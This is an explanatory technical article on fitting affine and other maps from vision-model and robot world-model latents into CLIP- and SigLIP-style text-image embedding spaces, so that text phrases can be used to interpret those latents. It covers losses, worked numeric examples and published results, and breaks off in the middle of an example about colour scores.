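# Linear maps from vision and agent representations into pretrained text-image embedding spaces

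## Encoders, latent states and shared text-image spaces

A vision model turns an image into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and computes its output from that vector. People cannot tell what the numbers mean by reading them. One remedy is to fit a linear map, in effect a single matrix, from the model's vectors into the vector space of a second model that represents both images and sentences. Researchers can then compare the mapped vectors with the vectors of sentences. They have tried strictly linear maps mostly on image classifiers, and have often used small nonlinear networks instead for robots and other agents.

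*ForeSay* (Xie, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies a task where mapping a vision model's outputs into a text-image space would be useful. A simulated robot arm has to put an object it is holding, such as a milk carton, into a basket without displacing the basket or anything else. Before each move, the planner samples 500 short motions, and a network predicts a representation of what the camera would record after each one. Each prediction consists of 256 vectors, one per image patch, with 1,408 numbers in each, or about 360,000 numbers in total. An engineer would like to know whether a prediction means "the carton is touching the basket", but none of its numbers is labelled "carton" or "touching", and the network was trained without text.

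### Encoders and cosine similarity

An encoder is the part of a network that turns an input into one or more vectors, which are called the model's latent state, or latent. A latent can represent an image that the camera has just taken or, as with the robot, a situation that has not happened yet. In models that handle text and images, such a vector is usually called an "embedding".

The standard way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

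$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two vectors, divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), which are perpendicular, it is 0. Cosine similarity depends only on the vectors' directions, so doubling a vector doesn't change it.

The calculation makes sense only within one space. Two encoders trained separately may produce vectors with different numbers of dimensions, and even when those numbers match, the seventh number in one vector has no particular relation to the seventh in the other. The robot's latents therefore cannot be compared directly with a sentence. They must first be mapped into a space where sentences and images already have comparable vectors.

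### CLIP and SigLIP

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, supplies such a space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. In each training step both encoders process a batch of N pairs, which gives N × N possible pairings of an image with a caption, of which N are real. Training raises the cosine similarity of the real pairings and lowers that of the others. With $x_i$ for the embedding of image i and $y_i$ for that of its caption, both scaled to length one, the loss is

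$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for image i from all the captions in the batch, and the second is the probability of picking the right image for caption i. The number t, learned along with the model's other parameters, sets how strongly small differences in cosine affect these probabilities. Losses that compare real pairs with mismatched ones are called "contrastive".

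Take a batch of three pairs with these invented cosines:

| | "a carton above a basket" | "a dog on a sofa" | "a carton touching a basket" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 (carton above basket) | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Image 2 (dog) | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Image 3 (carton touching basket) | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

With t = 10, image 1 gets its own caption with probability e³/(e³ + e⁰ + e²), or about 0.71, and the dog gets its caption with probability 0.91. The loss is about 0.26, and nearly nine tenths of it comes from the two carton pairs, so they will affect training most. Without the third pair in the batch, the probability for image 1 would rise to 0.95 with no change in the encoders. The pressure to separate "above" from "touching" therefore depends on both kinds of scene appearing in the same batch. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, which helps, but how often two such scenes appeared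 together, with captions that mentioned the difference, depended on what people write on the web.

CLIP uses one matrix per encoder to map the encoder's output into the shared text-image space, so this last step is linear. Earlier contrastive models had used a small nonlinear network for this step, but Radford and colleagues noticed no difference in training efficiency between the two.

SigLIP, from Google DeepMind, has the same two-encoder layout and a different loss. CLIP's captions compete with one another for each image. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, replaced this competition with a separate yes-or-no decision for every pairing:

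$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(m_{ij}\,(t\,x_i\cdot y_j+b)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Here $m_{ij}$ is 1 for a real pair and −1 for any other, and b is a second learned number. The batch of three requires nine yes-or-no decisions, and three of the answers are yes. A batch of 32,000 pairs requires about a billion decisions, and only one answer in 32,000 is yes. Zhai and colleagues therefore start b at −10 and t at 10, so that every pairing begins as a probable mismatch (a cosine of 0.3 gives a match probability of about 0.0009). The first training steps then don't have to correct the imbalance. The sigmoid loss did clearly better than CLIP's in batches smaller than about 16,000 pairs, but the difference shrank with larger batches.

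Neither loss gives a cosine a fixed meaning on its own. Adding 0.1 to every cosine in the table would not change CLIP's loss, and in SigLIP a change in b could offset the addition. A cosine of 0.2 between a mapped latent and "touching the basket" is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison, such as the same latent's cosine with another sentence or the same sentence's cosine with another latent.

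### Classification without labelled examples

A trained text-image model can sort images into classes without labelled examples of those classes, which is called zero-shot classification. The user embeds each class name with the text encoder and the image with the image encoder, then picks the class whose embedding has the highest cosine with the image's. If probabilities are needed, the user applies a softmax over the classes, the same kind of fraction as in CLIP's loss. According to *BiCLIP* (2026), users of SigLIP typically apply a softmax too, even though SigLIP is trained on yes-or-no decisions. The bias b then cancels out.

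On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy in this way. This matched the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet photographs. CLIP did poorly at counting objects in synthetic scenes and at judging the distance to the nearest car. Methods that map another model's latents into CLIP's space use the same text encoder and inherit its weaknesses.

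The text embeddings of the class names act as the weights of a linear classifier. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) therefore treats prompts as linear probes, which are simple classifiers on top of a frozen encoder. The weights come from the text encoder rather than from training on labelled examples, as they would in an ordinary probe.

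A class name alone makes a poor query because it can be ambiguous and because captions on the web are seldom one word long. ImageNet, for example, has separate classes for the construction crane and the bird, and "crane" could mean either. Radford and colleagues therefore put the name into a template, "A photo of a {label}.", which raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points. More specific templates helped on narrower datasets. For pet breeds, they added "a type of pet", which makes clear that "boxer" means the dog and not the athlete. They then embedded each name in 80 different templates and averaged the embeddings, which added another 3.5 points. Because they averaged the embeddings, each class still has one vector, and a query takes no more computation than before.

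The same averaging works for any phrase, whether or not it names a class. The result is a concept vector:

$$c=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g\big(\text{template}_k(\text{phrase})\big)$$

where g is the text encoder and K the number of templates. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, built such vectors for phrases like "red food" and "in a tree", and compared them with the latents of image classifiers after an affine map, which is a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector. The cosine between a mapped latent and a concept vector is the concept score.

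CLIP is no longer the strongest model of its kind. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) adds captioning, self-distillation (matching features from partial views of an image to those from the whole) and masked-patch prediction to SigLIP's sigmoid loss. For encoders of the same size and input resolution, the paper reports zero-shot ImageNet accuracies of 68.3% for CLIP, 76.2% for SigLIP and 78.2% for SigLIP 2, though the models differ in training data as well as losses. The SigLIP family still led in October 2026. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks vision encoders inside multimodal language models, and SigLIP 2 variants take the top nine places.

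### Concept vectors from example images

Before text-image models, finding the direction for a concept in a network's activations required example images. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector. To obtain one for "striped", an analyst runs photographs of striped things and random photographs through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side. Some experiments used only about 30 images per concept.

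Kim and colleagues used these vectors to measure influence. They nudged a zebra photograph's latent a tiny distance along the "striped" direction and computed how fast the network's score for "zebra" changed:

$$S(x)=\nabla h(f(x))\cdot v$$

with f(x) the latent, h the rest of the network up to the zebra score, and v the concept activation vector at length one. Their summary figure is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive. They also pointed out a trap: any random collection of images yields a vector too. As a safeguard they retrained the classifier, typically 500 times, against fresh random photographs and kept only those concepts whose results stayed consistent. Later work found further trouble. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes concept activation vectors that disagree from layer to layer, overlap with other concepts, or depend on where in the image the concept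 appears.

For the robot, this older method would need a folder of frames showing cartons touching baskets, and another folder for every further relation the engineer thought of. With a text-image space, someone fits the map once per model, and each new concept then needs only a phrase. The drawback is that a text concept vector comes from a different network, whereas a concept activation vector comes from the network's own latents, so the text direction for "touching" need not correspond to anything the robot's predictor uses. Unlike Kim's derivative, a concept score alone also does not measure influence.

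### World models

A world model is a network that predicts how an agent's latent state changes after an action. V-JEPA 2-AC, the network behind the robot example, predicts features rather than pixels. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained a video encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by having it fill in the features of masked patches. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor with about 300 million parameters on under 62 hours of robot-arm video, with no labels for task, reward or success. The predictor takes the features of the current frame, the position of the arm and a candidate action, and outputs the features of the next frame on a 16 × 16 grid, which gives the 256 patches. Planning requires a photograph of the goal. The planner encodes the photograph and searches for the actions whose predicted features are closest to it, measured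 by the sum of absolute differences. The readout is the rule that turns a prediction into a score, which here is the distance to a goal image.

Dreamer-style models learn latents that predict images and rewards. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third generation, whose latent has two parts: a running memory $h_t$, which the model updates from the previous latent and action, and a representation $z_t$ of the current input. The model uses both to reconstruct the input image and to predict the reward and whether the episode continues. To simulate experience without camera images, it predicts $z_t$ from $h_t$ at each step. An actor network, which chooses actions, and a critic network, which estimates their value, learn from these simulated sequences of latents. Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable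 World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), replaces the recurrent memory with a transformer that predicts compressed video frames, and trains its policy inside the world model from recorded data alone. The survey *World Models* (2026) calls the two approaches "predictive" and "generative" respectively. A decoder lets people see what a Dreamer model predicts, but someone would have to inspect every image, and the robot's planner produces 500 candidates per decision.

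### Pair, fit, query

The basic method has three steps. Both encoders, the source model under study and the target text-image model, stay frozen throughout.

1. **Pair.** Run the same images through the source and the target's image encoder, and store the two vectors for each image. With a world model, the source vector can also be a prediction: Xie and colleagues paired the predicted features for a recorded action with the SigLIP embedding of the frame that the action in fact led to.
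2. **Fit.** Find a map that takes each source vector close to its partner. For an affine map, Wz + b, this is ordinary least-squares regression.
3. **Query.** Embed a phrase with the target's text encoder, average over templates where that helps, and compute the cosine with the mapped latent.

Moayeri and colleagues followed the recipe with an affine map. Xie and colleagues instead used a contrastive loss to train a small network, called a head, on top of the frozen predictor. The head averages the 256 patch vectors and passes the result through two layers with a nonlinearity between them. Such a network can compute functions of the latent that no matrix can, so its success with robot predictions does not show that a linear map would have done as well.

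Text enters only at the third step. During fitting, the map learns where images of cartons touching baskets lie in the target space. The user then relies on CLIP's or SigLIP's own training to have placed the sentence in a matching direction. This holds only roughly, because text and image embeddings occupy separate regions of the space (the modality gap).

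## Fitting an affine map between two encoders

To fit an affine map, a researcher runs N images through both encoders and looks for the matrix W and the constant vector b that best turn one set of vectors into the other. With $z_i$ for the source's latent of image i and $y_i$ for the target's embedding of the same image, "best" means the smallest mean squared error:

$$E(W,b)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|Wz_i+b-y_i\|^2$$

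The derivative with respect to b is zero when $b=\bar y-W\bar z$, where the bars stand for averages over the images. The map therefore sends the average latent to the average embedding, and only the deviations from these averages remain to fit. Call the deviations $\tilde z_i$ and $\tilde y_i$, and collect them in two matrices:

$$C_{zz}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\tilde z_i\tilde z_i^{\top},\qquad C_{yz}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\tilde y_i\tilde z_i^{\top}$$

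$C_{zz}$ holds the variances and covariances of the source's numbers, and $C_{yz}$ holds the covariances between the target's numbers and the source's. The derivative with respect to W is zero when $WC_{zz}=C_{yz}$, so $W=C_{yz}C_{zz}^{-1}$ if the inverse exists. Often it barely does, because some of the source's numbers nearly repeat others, and W then gets huge entries that fit noise. A ridge term prevents this. It adds λ times the sum of W's squared entries to the error, and the solution becomes

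$$W=C_{yz}\,(C_{zz}+\lambda I)^{-1}$$

Each $y_i$ comes from the target's image encoder, so fitting the map requires no text, such as captions, class labels or a list of concepts.

### An example with four images

Suppose a robot's camera records a red or a white carton above a red or a white basket, and the two encoders produce these invented vectors:

| Image | Source latent z | Target embedding y |
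|---|---|---|
| Red carton, red basket | (5, 2) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Red carton, white basket | (5, 0) | (0.4, 0.2) |
| White carton, red basket | (1, 2) | (0.4, 0.2) |
| White carton, white basket | (1, 0) | (0.0, 0.6) |

The source's first number depends on the carton's colour and its second on the basket's. The target's first number is the amount of red in the scene, and its second is higher when the two colours match. The averages are (3, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), which gives

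$$C_{zz}=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad C_{yz}=\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0.2\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad W=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.2\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad b=\begin{pmatrix}-0.1\\0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

For the red carton and red basket, the map correctly computes the amount of red as 0.1 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.8, and it gets the amount right for the other three images too. But it outputs 0.4 for the second number every time, because whether the colours match depends on both colours jointly, and no weighted sum of the two can express that.

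The first row of W also shows that an affine map can amplify a weak distinction in the source relative to a stronger one. The source separates red from white cartons by 4 units and red from white baskets by only 2, but after the map both differences are 0.4.

With a ridge term of λ = 1, the first row becomes (0.08, 0.1). The carton's weight falls by a fifth and the basket's by half, because the penalty shrinks weights more where the source varies less. The red carton above a white basket now gets 0.46 for redness and the reverse combination gets 0.34, though the target gives both 0.4. We use a large λ only for illustration, but a smaller one distorts the values in the same direction.

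### R² and retained accuracy

R² is the share of the variance in the target's embeddings that the map predicts, computed on images that the fit did not use:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i\|Wz_i+b-y_i\|^2}{\sum_i\|y_i-\bar y\|^2}$$

In the example, which has no held-out images, the error is 0.04 per image and the variance is 0.12, so R² is 0.67. Some software computes R² separately for each coordinate of the target embedding and then averages, which here gives (1 + 0)/2, or 0.5. Both values look respectable even though the map loses one concept completely.

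Retained accuracy measures whether the target's own classifier still works on mapped latents:

$$\text{retained accuracy}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the target's classifier on } Wz+b}{\text{accuracy of the target's classifier on } y}$$

If the target is CLIP, the natural classifier is the set of class-name embeddings, so this test uses text even though the map is fitted without it.

### From stitched networks to CLIP

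Researchers joined networks with linear layers before CLIP existed. In 2015 Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced "stitching", in which they trained a linear layer to connect the lower layers of one image classifier to the upper layers of another. In 2021 Yamini Bansal and colleagues used stitching to compare the quality of representations, and Adrián Csiszárik and colleagues compared ways of training the layer. These studies aimed to compare networks, and they mostly joined networks of the same architecture.

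Moayeri and colleagues applied the linear layer from this work to a target model that also has a text encoder. They fitted affine maps between many pairs from a set of 27 encoders. Eight were CLIP models, and the other 19 were trained on ImageNet, some with class labels (supervised) and some without (self-supervised). *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) and *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) still fit the same kind of affine map into CLIP with the same squared error.

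Moayeri and colleagues fitted the map by gradient descent instead of the closed form, making six passes over ImageNet's training images with a weight decay that acts as a small ridge term. They also rescaled each encoder's vectors to a common variance, a step they call crucial because some encoders' outputs vary so little that numerical precision suffers. Two further reasons for rescaling seem to follow from the formulas. If the source's numbers in the example were a hundred times smaller, W would have to be a hundred times larger, and a fixed ridge penalty would push it almost to zero. Gradient descent would also need far more steps, since its progress along a direction is proportional to the variance in that direction.

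### How well affine maps fit

In many of the pairs R² was above 0.6. For maps into CLIP, the averages by type of source were:

| Source encoders | R² | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised ResNets | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Supervised vision transformers | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Self-supervised ResNets | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Self-supervised vision transformers | 0.71 | 0.82 |

A single matrix predicts most of the variance in CLIP's embeddings from the latents of ResNets and vision transformers, the two main designs of image encoder, though it leaves between a quarter and two fifths unpredicted. This is surprising because none of these source encoders saw a caption in training.

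R² and retained accuracy can rank maps differently. From supervised ResNets to supervised vision transformers, R² averaged only 0.35 but retained accuracy was 0.82. From CLIP models to self-supervised vision transformers, R² was 0.72 and retained accuracy 0.46. R² gives most weight to the directions in which the target's embeddings vary most, whereas a classifier depends on the directions that separate its classes, which may carry little of the variance. Querying mapped latents with phrases also depends on particular directions, so a high R² does not guarantee that the queries will work.

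Retained accuracy is also flawed because it can exceed 1. When Moayeri and colleagues mapped latents from supervised vision transformers to ResNets trained to resist adversarial images, the ResNets' classifiers were more accurate on the mapped latents than on the ResNets' own, with a ratio of 1.08. They attributed this to the transformers' richer representations. The ratio therefore depends on how much information the source's latents contain about ImageNet's classes, as well as on the map.

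A random fifth of ImageNet's training set, about 250,000 images, was roughly enough to fit a map that reached full accuracy. Images from only about a third of the classes were also roughly enough, so a map fitted on some 330 classes worked for the other 670 too. Both results come from mapping three source encoders into SimCLR, a self-supervised ResNet, and the fractions may differ for CLIP.

An affine map may work partly because different encoders arrange their largest variations similarly. Moayeri and colleagues reduced each encoder's latents to their 40 main directions of variation (principal components) and fitted affine maps between these shorter vectors. Among CLIP models the matrix was nearly diagonal, so each component of one encoder mainly predicted the same-numbered component of another. The pattern also held roughly among supervised ResNets and among self-supervised ones, but not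 among supervised vision transformers.

### The number of dimensions

Fits were weaker from sources with few dimensions into targets with many. This is because, whatever W is, the outputs from a 384-dimensional source lie within a slice of at most 384 dimensions in a 512-dimensional target space, and the map cannot reproduce variation outside that slice. Moayeri and colleagues say maps out of CLIP retained little accuracy mainly because CLIP's space has few dimensions, but that can't be the only reason. They describe their vision transformers as having fewer dimensions than CLIP, yet the maps from CLIP into supervised vision transformers had the lowest R² of all, 0.23.

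The direction of fitting also matters when a mapped latent is edited and then returned to the source space. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) compared two affine maps from CLIP back to the source, one using the pseudoinverse of W and the other fitted by a second regression from CLIP's embeddings to the source's latents. They took images with wheels, erased "wheels" from the mapped latents, mapped the results back and measured how strongly the concept still registered in the source space. The strength, initially about 0.92, fell to 0.79 with the fitted map but rose to 10.6 with the pseudoinverse, which makes no sense for an erased concept. A pseudoinverse magnifies the components that W shrinks, and an edited embedding is likely to contain some of them.

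They also mapped unedited latents into CLIP's space and back. For ResNet18, whose latents have 512 dimensions like CLIP's embeddings, the strength of one concept fell from 0.77 to 0.65. For VGG19, an older classifier with 4,096 dimensions, it fell from 0.99 to 0.44. Mapping back to VGG19 means going from 512 dimensions to 4,096, the direction in which affine maps do worst.

### A ResNet18 mapped into CLIP

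Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, fitted an affine map from a ResNet18 into CLIP, with 512 dimensions on each side. They used RIVAL10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with about 21,000 training images. On the test images, R² was 0.786 and the mean squared error was 0.963. These figures imply a variance of 0.963/(1 − 0.786), or 4.5, the value to which Moayeri and colleagues rescaled their vectors. The error is therefore probably in rescaled units and means little by itself.

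An R² of 0.786 is higher than the ImageNet averages, but the test is easier. With ten classes, a map that only sent each class to the right average embedding would account for all the variance between classes, and the ResNet18's last layer had been tuned to tell these ten apart.

Mangal and colleagues call an alignment "faithful" if the mapped latent equals the target's embedding for every image, and they show that theirs is not. In one case, CLIP correctly classified a photograph as a plane, while the ResNet18 classified it as a ship. CLIP's zero-shot classifier also classified the mapped latent as a ship. This is useful for studying the source encoder, because the mapped latent preserved the ResNet18's mistake. If R² were 1, every mapped latent would equal CLIP's embedding, and querying it would add nothing to what CLIP alone could reveal about the image. Some of the unpredicted variance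 comes from failure of the map and some from real disagreement between the encoders, but R² does not distinguish them.

### Training the map on class labels

Instead of imitating CLIP's image embeddings, a map can aim directly at the text. Moayeri and colleagues also trained affine maps on labelled ImageNet photographs so that each mapped latent had its highest cosine with the text embedding of the right class name. They compared the two kinds of map on zero-shot classification, using two ResNet-50s and two vision transformers as sources. The figures give the accuracy of the regression map minus that of the label-trained map, in percentage points:

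| Test datasets | All four sources | ResNets | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related to ImageNet | −5.0 | −1.5 | −8.5 |
| Unrelated to ImageNet | +11.2 | +14.7 | +7.7 |

The related datasets include coarser groupings of ImageNet's classes and small photographs of animals and vehicles. The unrelated ones cover hair colour, textures, plain colours, geometric shapes and house numbers.

The difference arises because the two losses penalise different errors. Regression penalises a mistake in any of the 512 numbers of CLIP's embedding, including those that matter for texture or hair colour. The label-trained map only has to separate 1,000 class names, so it can discard everything else without penalty. In the four-image example, labels distinguishing red cartons from white ones would not constrain how the map treats the basket.

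Labels helped more with vision transformers than with ResNets. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the transformers' smaller latents make the regression "under-determined". "Over-constrained" would be more accurate, since there are far more images than weights and no matrix can fit them all. They are right, though, that it is easier to move classes into separate clusters than to reproduce a whole embedding.

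Regression is the better of the two choices for the robot because its camera frames have no class labels and the engineer doesn't know beforehand which relations between objects will matter.

### Orthogonal maps

An orthogonal map rotates or reflects vectors and may scale them all by the same factor, so $W^{\top}W=kI$ for some constant $k$. It keeps every angle and every ratio of lengths. In the example, it would keep the carton's colour difference twice as large as the basket's, where least squares made them equal. When the two spaces have the same number of dimensions and $k=1$, the solution again has a closed form, $W=UV^{\top}$, where $USV^{\top}$ is the singular value decomposition of $C_{yz}$. An orthogonal map fits worse than least squares where the target stretches some directions and compresses others.

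Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, give a reason to keep the map close to orthogonal. They split a vision transformer's final latent into a sum of contributions from its parts, such as single attention heads, and map each contribution into CLIP's space with its own matrix. They want a part's dominant feature to remain dominant after the mapping. They prove that if no vector may end up shorter than a vector it used to exceed in length, whether the two come from the same part or different parts, every matrix must be a multiple of an orthogonal one. No map into fewer dimensions can satisfy this exactly, because it sends some nonzero vectors to zero. In practice, they train the matrices with a cosine-based loss plus a penalty for departures from orthogonality.

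To test the maps, they described each part of DeiT, a supervised vision transformer, with ten ImageNet class names. They chose the names once with DeiT's own classifier and once with the mapped contributions and CLIP's text encoder. With one unconstrained linear map for all parts, 8% of the names agreed. Using a separate map for each part accounted for most of the improvement, raising agreement to 15.5%, and adding the orthogonality penalty raised it to 18.5%. Even the best variant disagreed with DeiT's classifier on about four in five names, though some of the mismatches were near-synonyms or similar objects.

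### Comparing images with anchors instead of fitting a map

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, avoid fitting altogether. They choose a set of anchor images $a_1,\dots,a_m$ and describe every other image by its cosines with the anchors:

$$r(x)=\big(\cos(f(x),f(a_1)),\dots,\cos(f(x),f(a_m))\big)$$

Two encoders that use the same anchors produce lists of the same length, and the seventh entry in each list is the similarity to anchor seven. If the two latent spaces differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a change of scale, the lists are identical, but shifting a whole space changes them. Moschella and colleagues tested the idea on two sets of English word vectors trained on different data. The cosine between the two vectors for the same word averaged 0.01 before conversion and 0.86 after conversion with 300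 anchor words.

Modern encoders often differ by more than a rotation. Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, trained a classifier on the relative representations of a small vision transformer and applied it to those of RexNet, a convolutional network, with 20 classes of small photographs. With random anchors and cosines the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 57. A classifier trained on RexNet's own latents scored 82. They then replaced single anchor images with learned weighted averages of images, and the cosine with

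$$s(x,a)=(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)$$

where μ is the mean of the latents and Σ their covariance matrix. This similarity doesn't change under any invertible affine map. The score rose to 79.

The new similarity brings the method very close to least squares. Without a ridge term, the fitted map can be written as

$$W\tilde z=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\tilde z_i^{\top}C_{zz}^{-1}\tilde z\big)\,\tilde y_i$$

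The bracketed term is Svendsen's similarity between the new latent and training image i. An affine fit in effect treats every training image as an anchor and sums their target embeddings, weighted by these similarities. Relative representations need far fewer paired images, but regression gives a vector in the target space, where it can be compared directly with text embeddings.

### Contrastive training

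A head can also learn from comparisons, using an adapted version of CLIP's loss for images and captions. The head's output for image i replaces the image embedding, and the target's embedding of the same image replaces the caption embedding. Xie and colleagues used a loss of this type to train the nonlinear head attached to their robot's predictor.

Squared error penalizes every deviation from the target's embedding, including errors in length and errors common to all images, while a contrastive loss penalizes only errors that make the images in a batch harder to tell apart. The contrastive loss suits a planner, which has to rank similar candidate motions, but it lets the mapped latents drift farther from the target's own image embeddings. Either loss can be used to train a matrix or a deep network, so a paper's results with a "contrastive head" don't show how much of the success comes from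 the loss and how much from the nonlinearity.

### Should the map be affine?

Moayeri and colleagues restrict the map to affine functions because a more flexible one might change the meaning of what it maps. In an extreme case, the source encoder simply outputs the image's pixels. A large enough network could learn to turn those pixels into CLIP embeddings, since CLIP's image encoder does just that. Queries about cartons and baskets would then succeed, and a careless reader would conclude that the pixels represent contact between objects, when in fact the map had computed that representation.

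The four-image example shows the same thing on a small scale. The affine map did not capture whether the colours matched. Adding the product term $0.1\,\tilde z_1\tilde z_2$ makes the second number exactly right, 0.6 for the two matching scenes and 0.2 for the others. But the source stored only the two colours, so the comparison between them comes from the product term.

A further argument for image classifiers is that their last layer is usually linear, so a matrix can extract only the sort of information that this layer could also have used. Uselis and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that embeddings must represent concepts linearly and in perpendicular directions if one fixed set of linear probes is to recognise those concepts in every combination, including combinations absent from training. Because this argument assumes linear probes, it fits CLIP, whose text embeddings act as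 such probes, better than it fits an arbitrary source whose later layers are nonlinear.

Conversely, an affine map may miss information that the source holds in another form. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) gives some evidence that such storage is common. It estimates the direction in which a latent moves when the number of objects in a picture changes, and checks whether that direction works for other kinds of picture. In supervised encoders, the direction estimated from pictures of dots scored 0.50 on other dot pictures and 0.04 on pictures of fingers. Count was encoded linearly within each kind of picture, but the direction differed between them. In CLIP, most directions transferred better than chance, though often weakly (0.11 from dots to fingers). Such differences make an affine map harder to fit, but one matrix can still send two source directions to the same target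 direction, provided that neither represents something else in other images.

This worry matters more for agents than for classifiers, because a world model's predictor is a nonlinear network that takes latents as input and can use information that an affine map can't extract. If an affine map doesn't recover "touching" from the robot's predicted latents, the planner may still be using that information. Restricting the map to be affine also doesn't stop it from relying on correlations. If every red carton in the training images stood above a red basket, an affine map fitted by least squares could predict the basket's colour from the carton's.

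Neither an affine map nor a small nonlinear network is safe to rely on alone, so it makes sense to train both on the same pairs and compare them on held-out images. Canizales and colleagues mention such a network as a possible remedy for the poor VGG19 fit, but keep their map linear. If the network does no better, the affine map has missed little that a small network could recover. If it does much better, the source encodes features from which the target's representation can be computed, but only tests on the source itself can show whether its own later layers combine them.

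## What text queries recover from vision encoders

Later work with affine maps into CLIP builds on experiments by Moayeri and colleagues. Their source encoders had about 25 million parameters each and were trained only on ImageNet, which is about 0.3% the size of CLIP's training set. They fitted an affine map from each encoder into the space of CLIP ViT-B/16, a transformer with about 80 million parameters, and used the mapped latents for zero-shot classification. CLIP's own accuracy served as a rough upper bound, since CLIP is the larger model and its image and text encoders were trained together.

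### Objects, digits and scenes

The queries worked well for broad categories of familiar objects. On a task with 17 kinds of animal, such as salamanders, turtles and lizards, self-supervised transformers reached 85% accuracy, compared with 6% for random guessing. The map's training images included these animals but had no labels. The queries also worked well on several datasets from outside ImageNet, where a few of the mapped encoders beat CLIP.

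On handwritten digits and house numbers, most encoders scored only slightly above chance. A ResNet trained to resist adversarial images was about twice as accurate as the others on handwritten digits, but still far behind CLIP, which also performs poorly on them. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the encoders don't represent what distinguishes one digit from another, because training on ImageNet does little to teach it. The map could also be at fault, since the data used to fit it contained few digits. Training a linear classifier on labelled digits would help to distinguish these explanations. If it can identify digits from the same latents, the latents contain the information and the map failed to preserve it.

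Phrases can pick out more than an object's class. For "red food", the American lobster class had the highest average score, and the lowest-scoring lobster photographs showed uncooked lobsters, which are not red. Moayeri and colleagues chose such examples for illustration, so they also ran a systematic test on RIVAL10, a dataset of photographs labeled for 28 attributes. They used a mapped ResNet-50 and measured AUROC, the probability that a random image with the attribute gets a higher concept score than a random image without it. The average AUROC was 0.8, where chance is 0.5, and 72% of the attributes reached at least 0.75. Attributes that name parts of objects scored highest, and some were nearly perfect.

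That result somewhat overstates how well the method works. RIVAL10 has only ten classes, and its attributes are closely correlated with them: a linear classifier given only the true attribute labels can predict the class with 94.5% accuracy. An encoder that recognises trucks will therefore correctly give photographs of trucks high scores for "wheels", even if it does not represent wheels themselves.

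Concept scores can also describe a whole dataset. ObjectNet consists of photographs taken in people's homes, and ImageNet classifiers do poorly on it. A mapped ResNet-50 gave clearly higher scores for "indoors" on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, and a statistical test confirmed the shift. Comparing two distributions is easier than judging single images because individual errors partly average out. But Moayeri and colleagues fitted the map on ImageNet, so unfamiliar photographs might shift many scores at once. Comparing scores for an unrelated phrase on both datasets would help test for this.

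### The puzzle of colour

Most of the mapped encoders were better than CLIP at identifying colours, which Moayeri and colleagues take as a hint that CLIP is not very sensitive to colour. But in RIVAL10's photographs, the text queries recovered colours less reliably than any other attributes.

The first test is tiny. It has eleven images, each a uniform patch of one colour, so a single patch changes the accuracy by nine points. The two tests also make different comparisons. For a patch, the encoder's scores for eleven colour names compete with one another, whereas AUROC compares the scores of many photographs for one colour name. An encoder can pass the first and fail the second, as these invented scores show:

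| | "red" | "blue" |
|---|---|---|
| Red truck in snow | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Blue truck at sunset | 0.22 | 0.24 |

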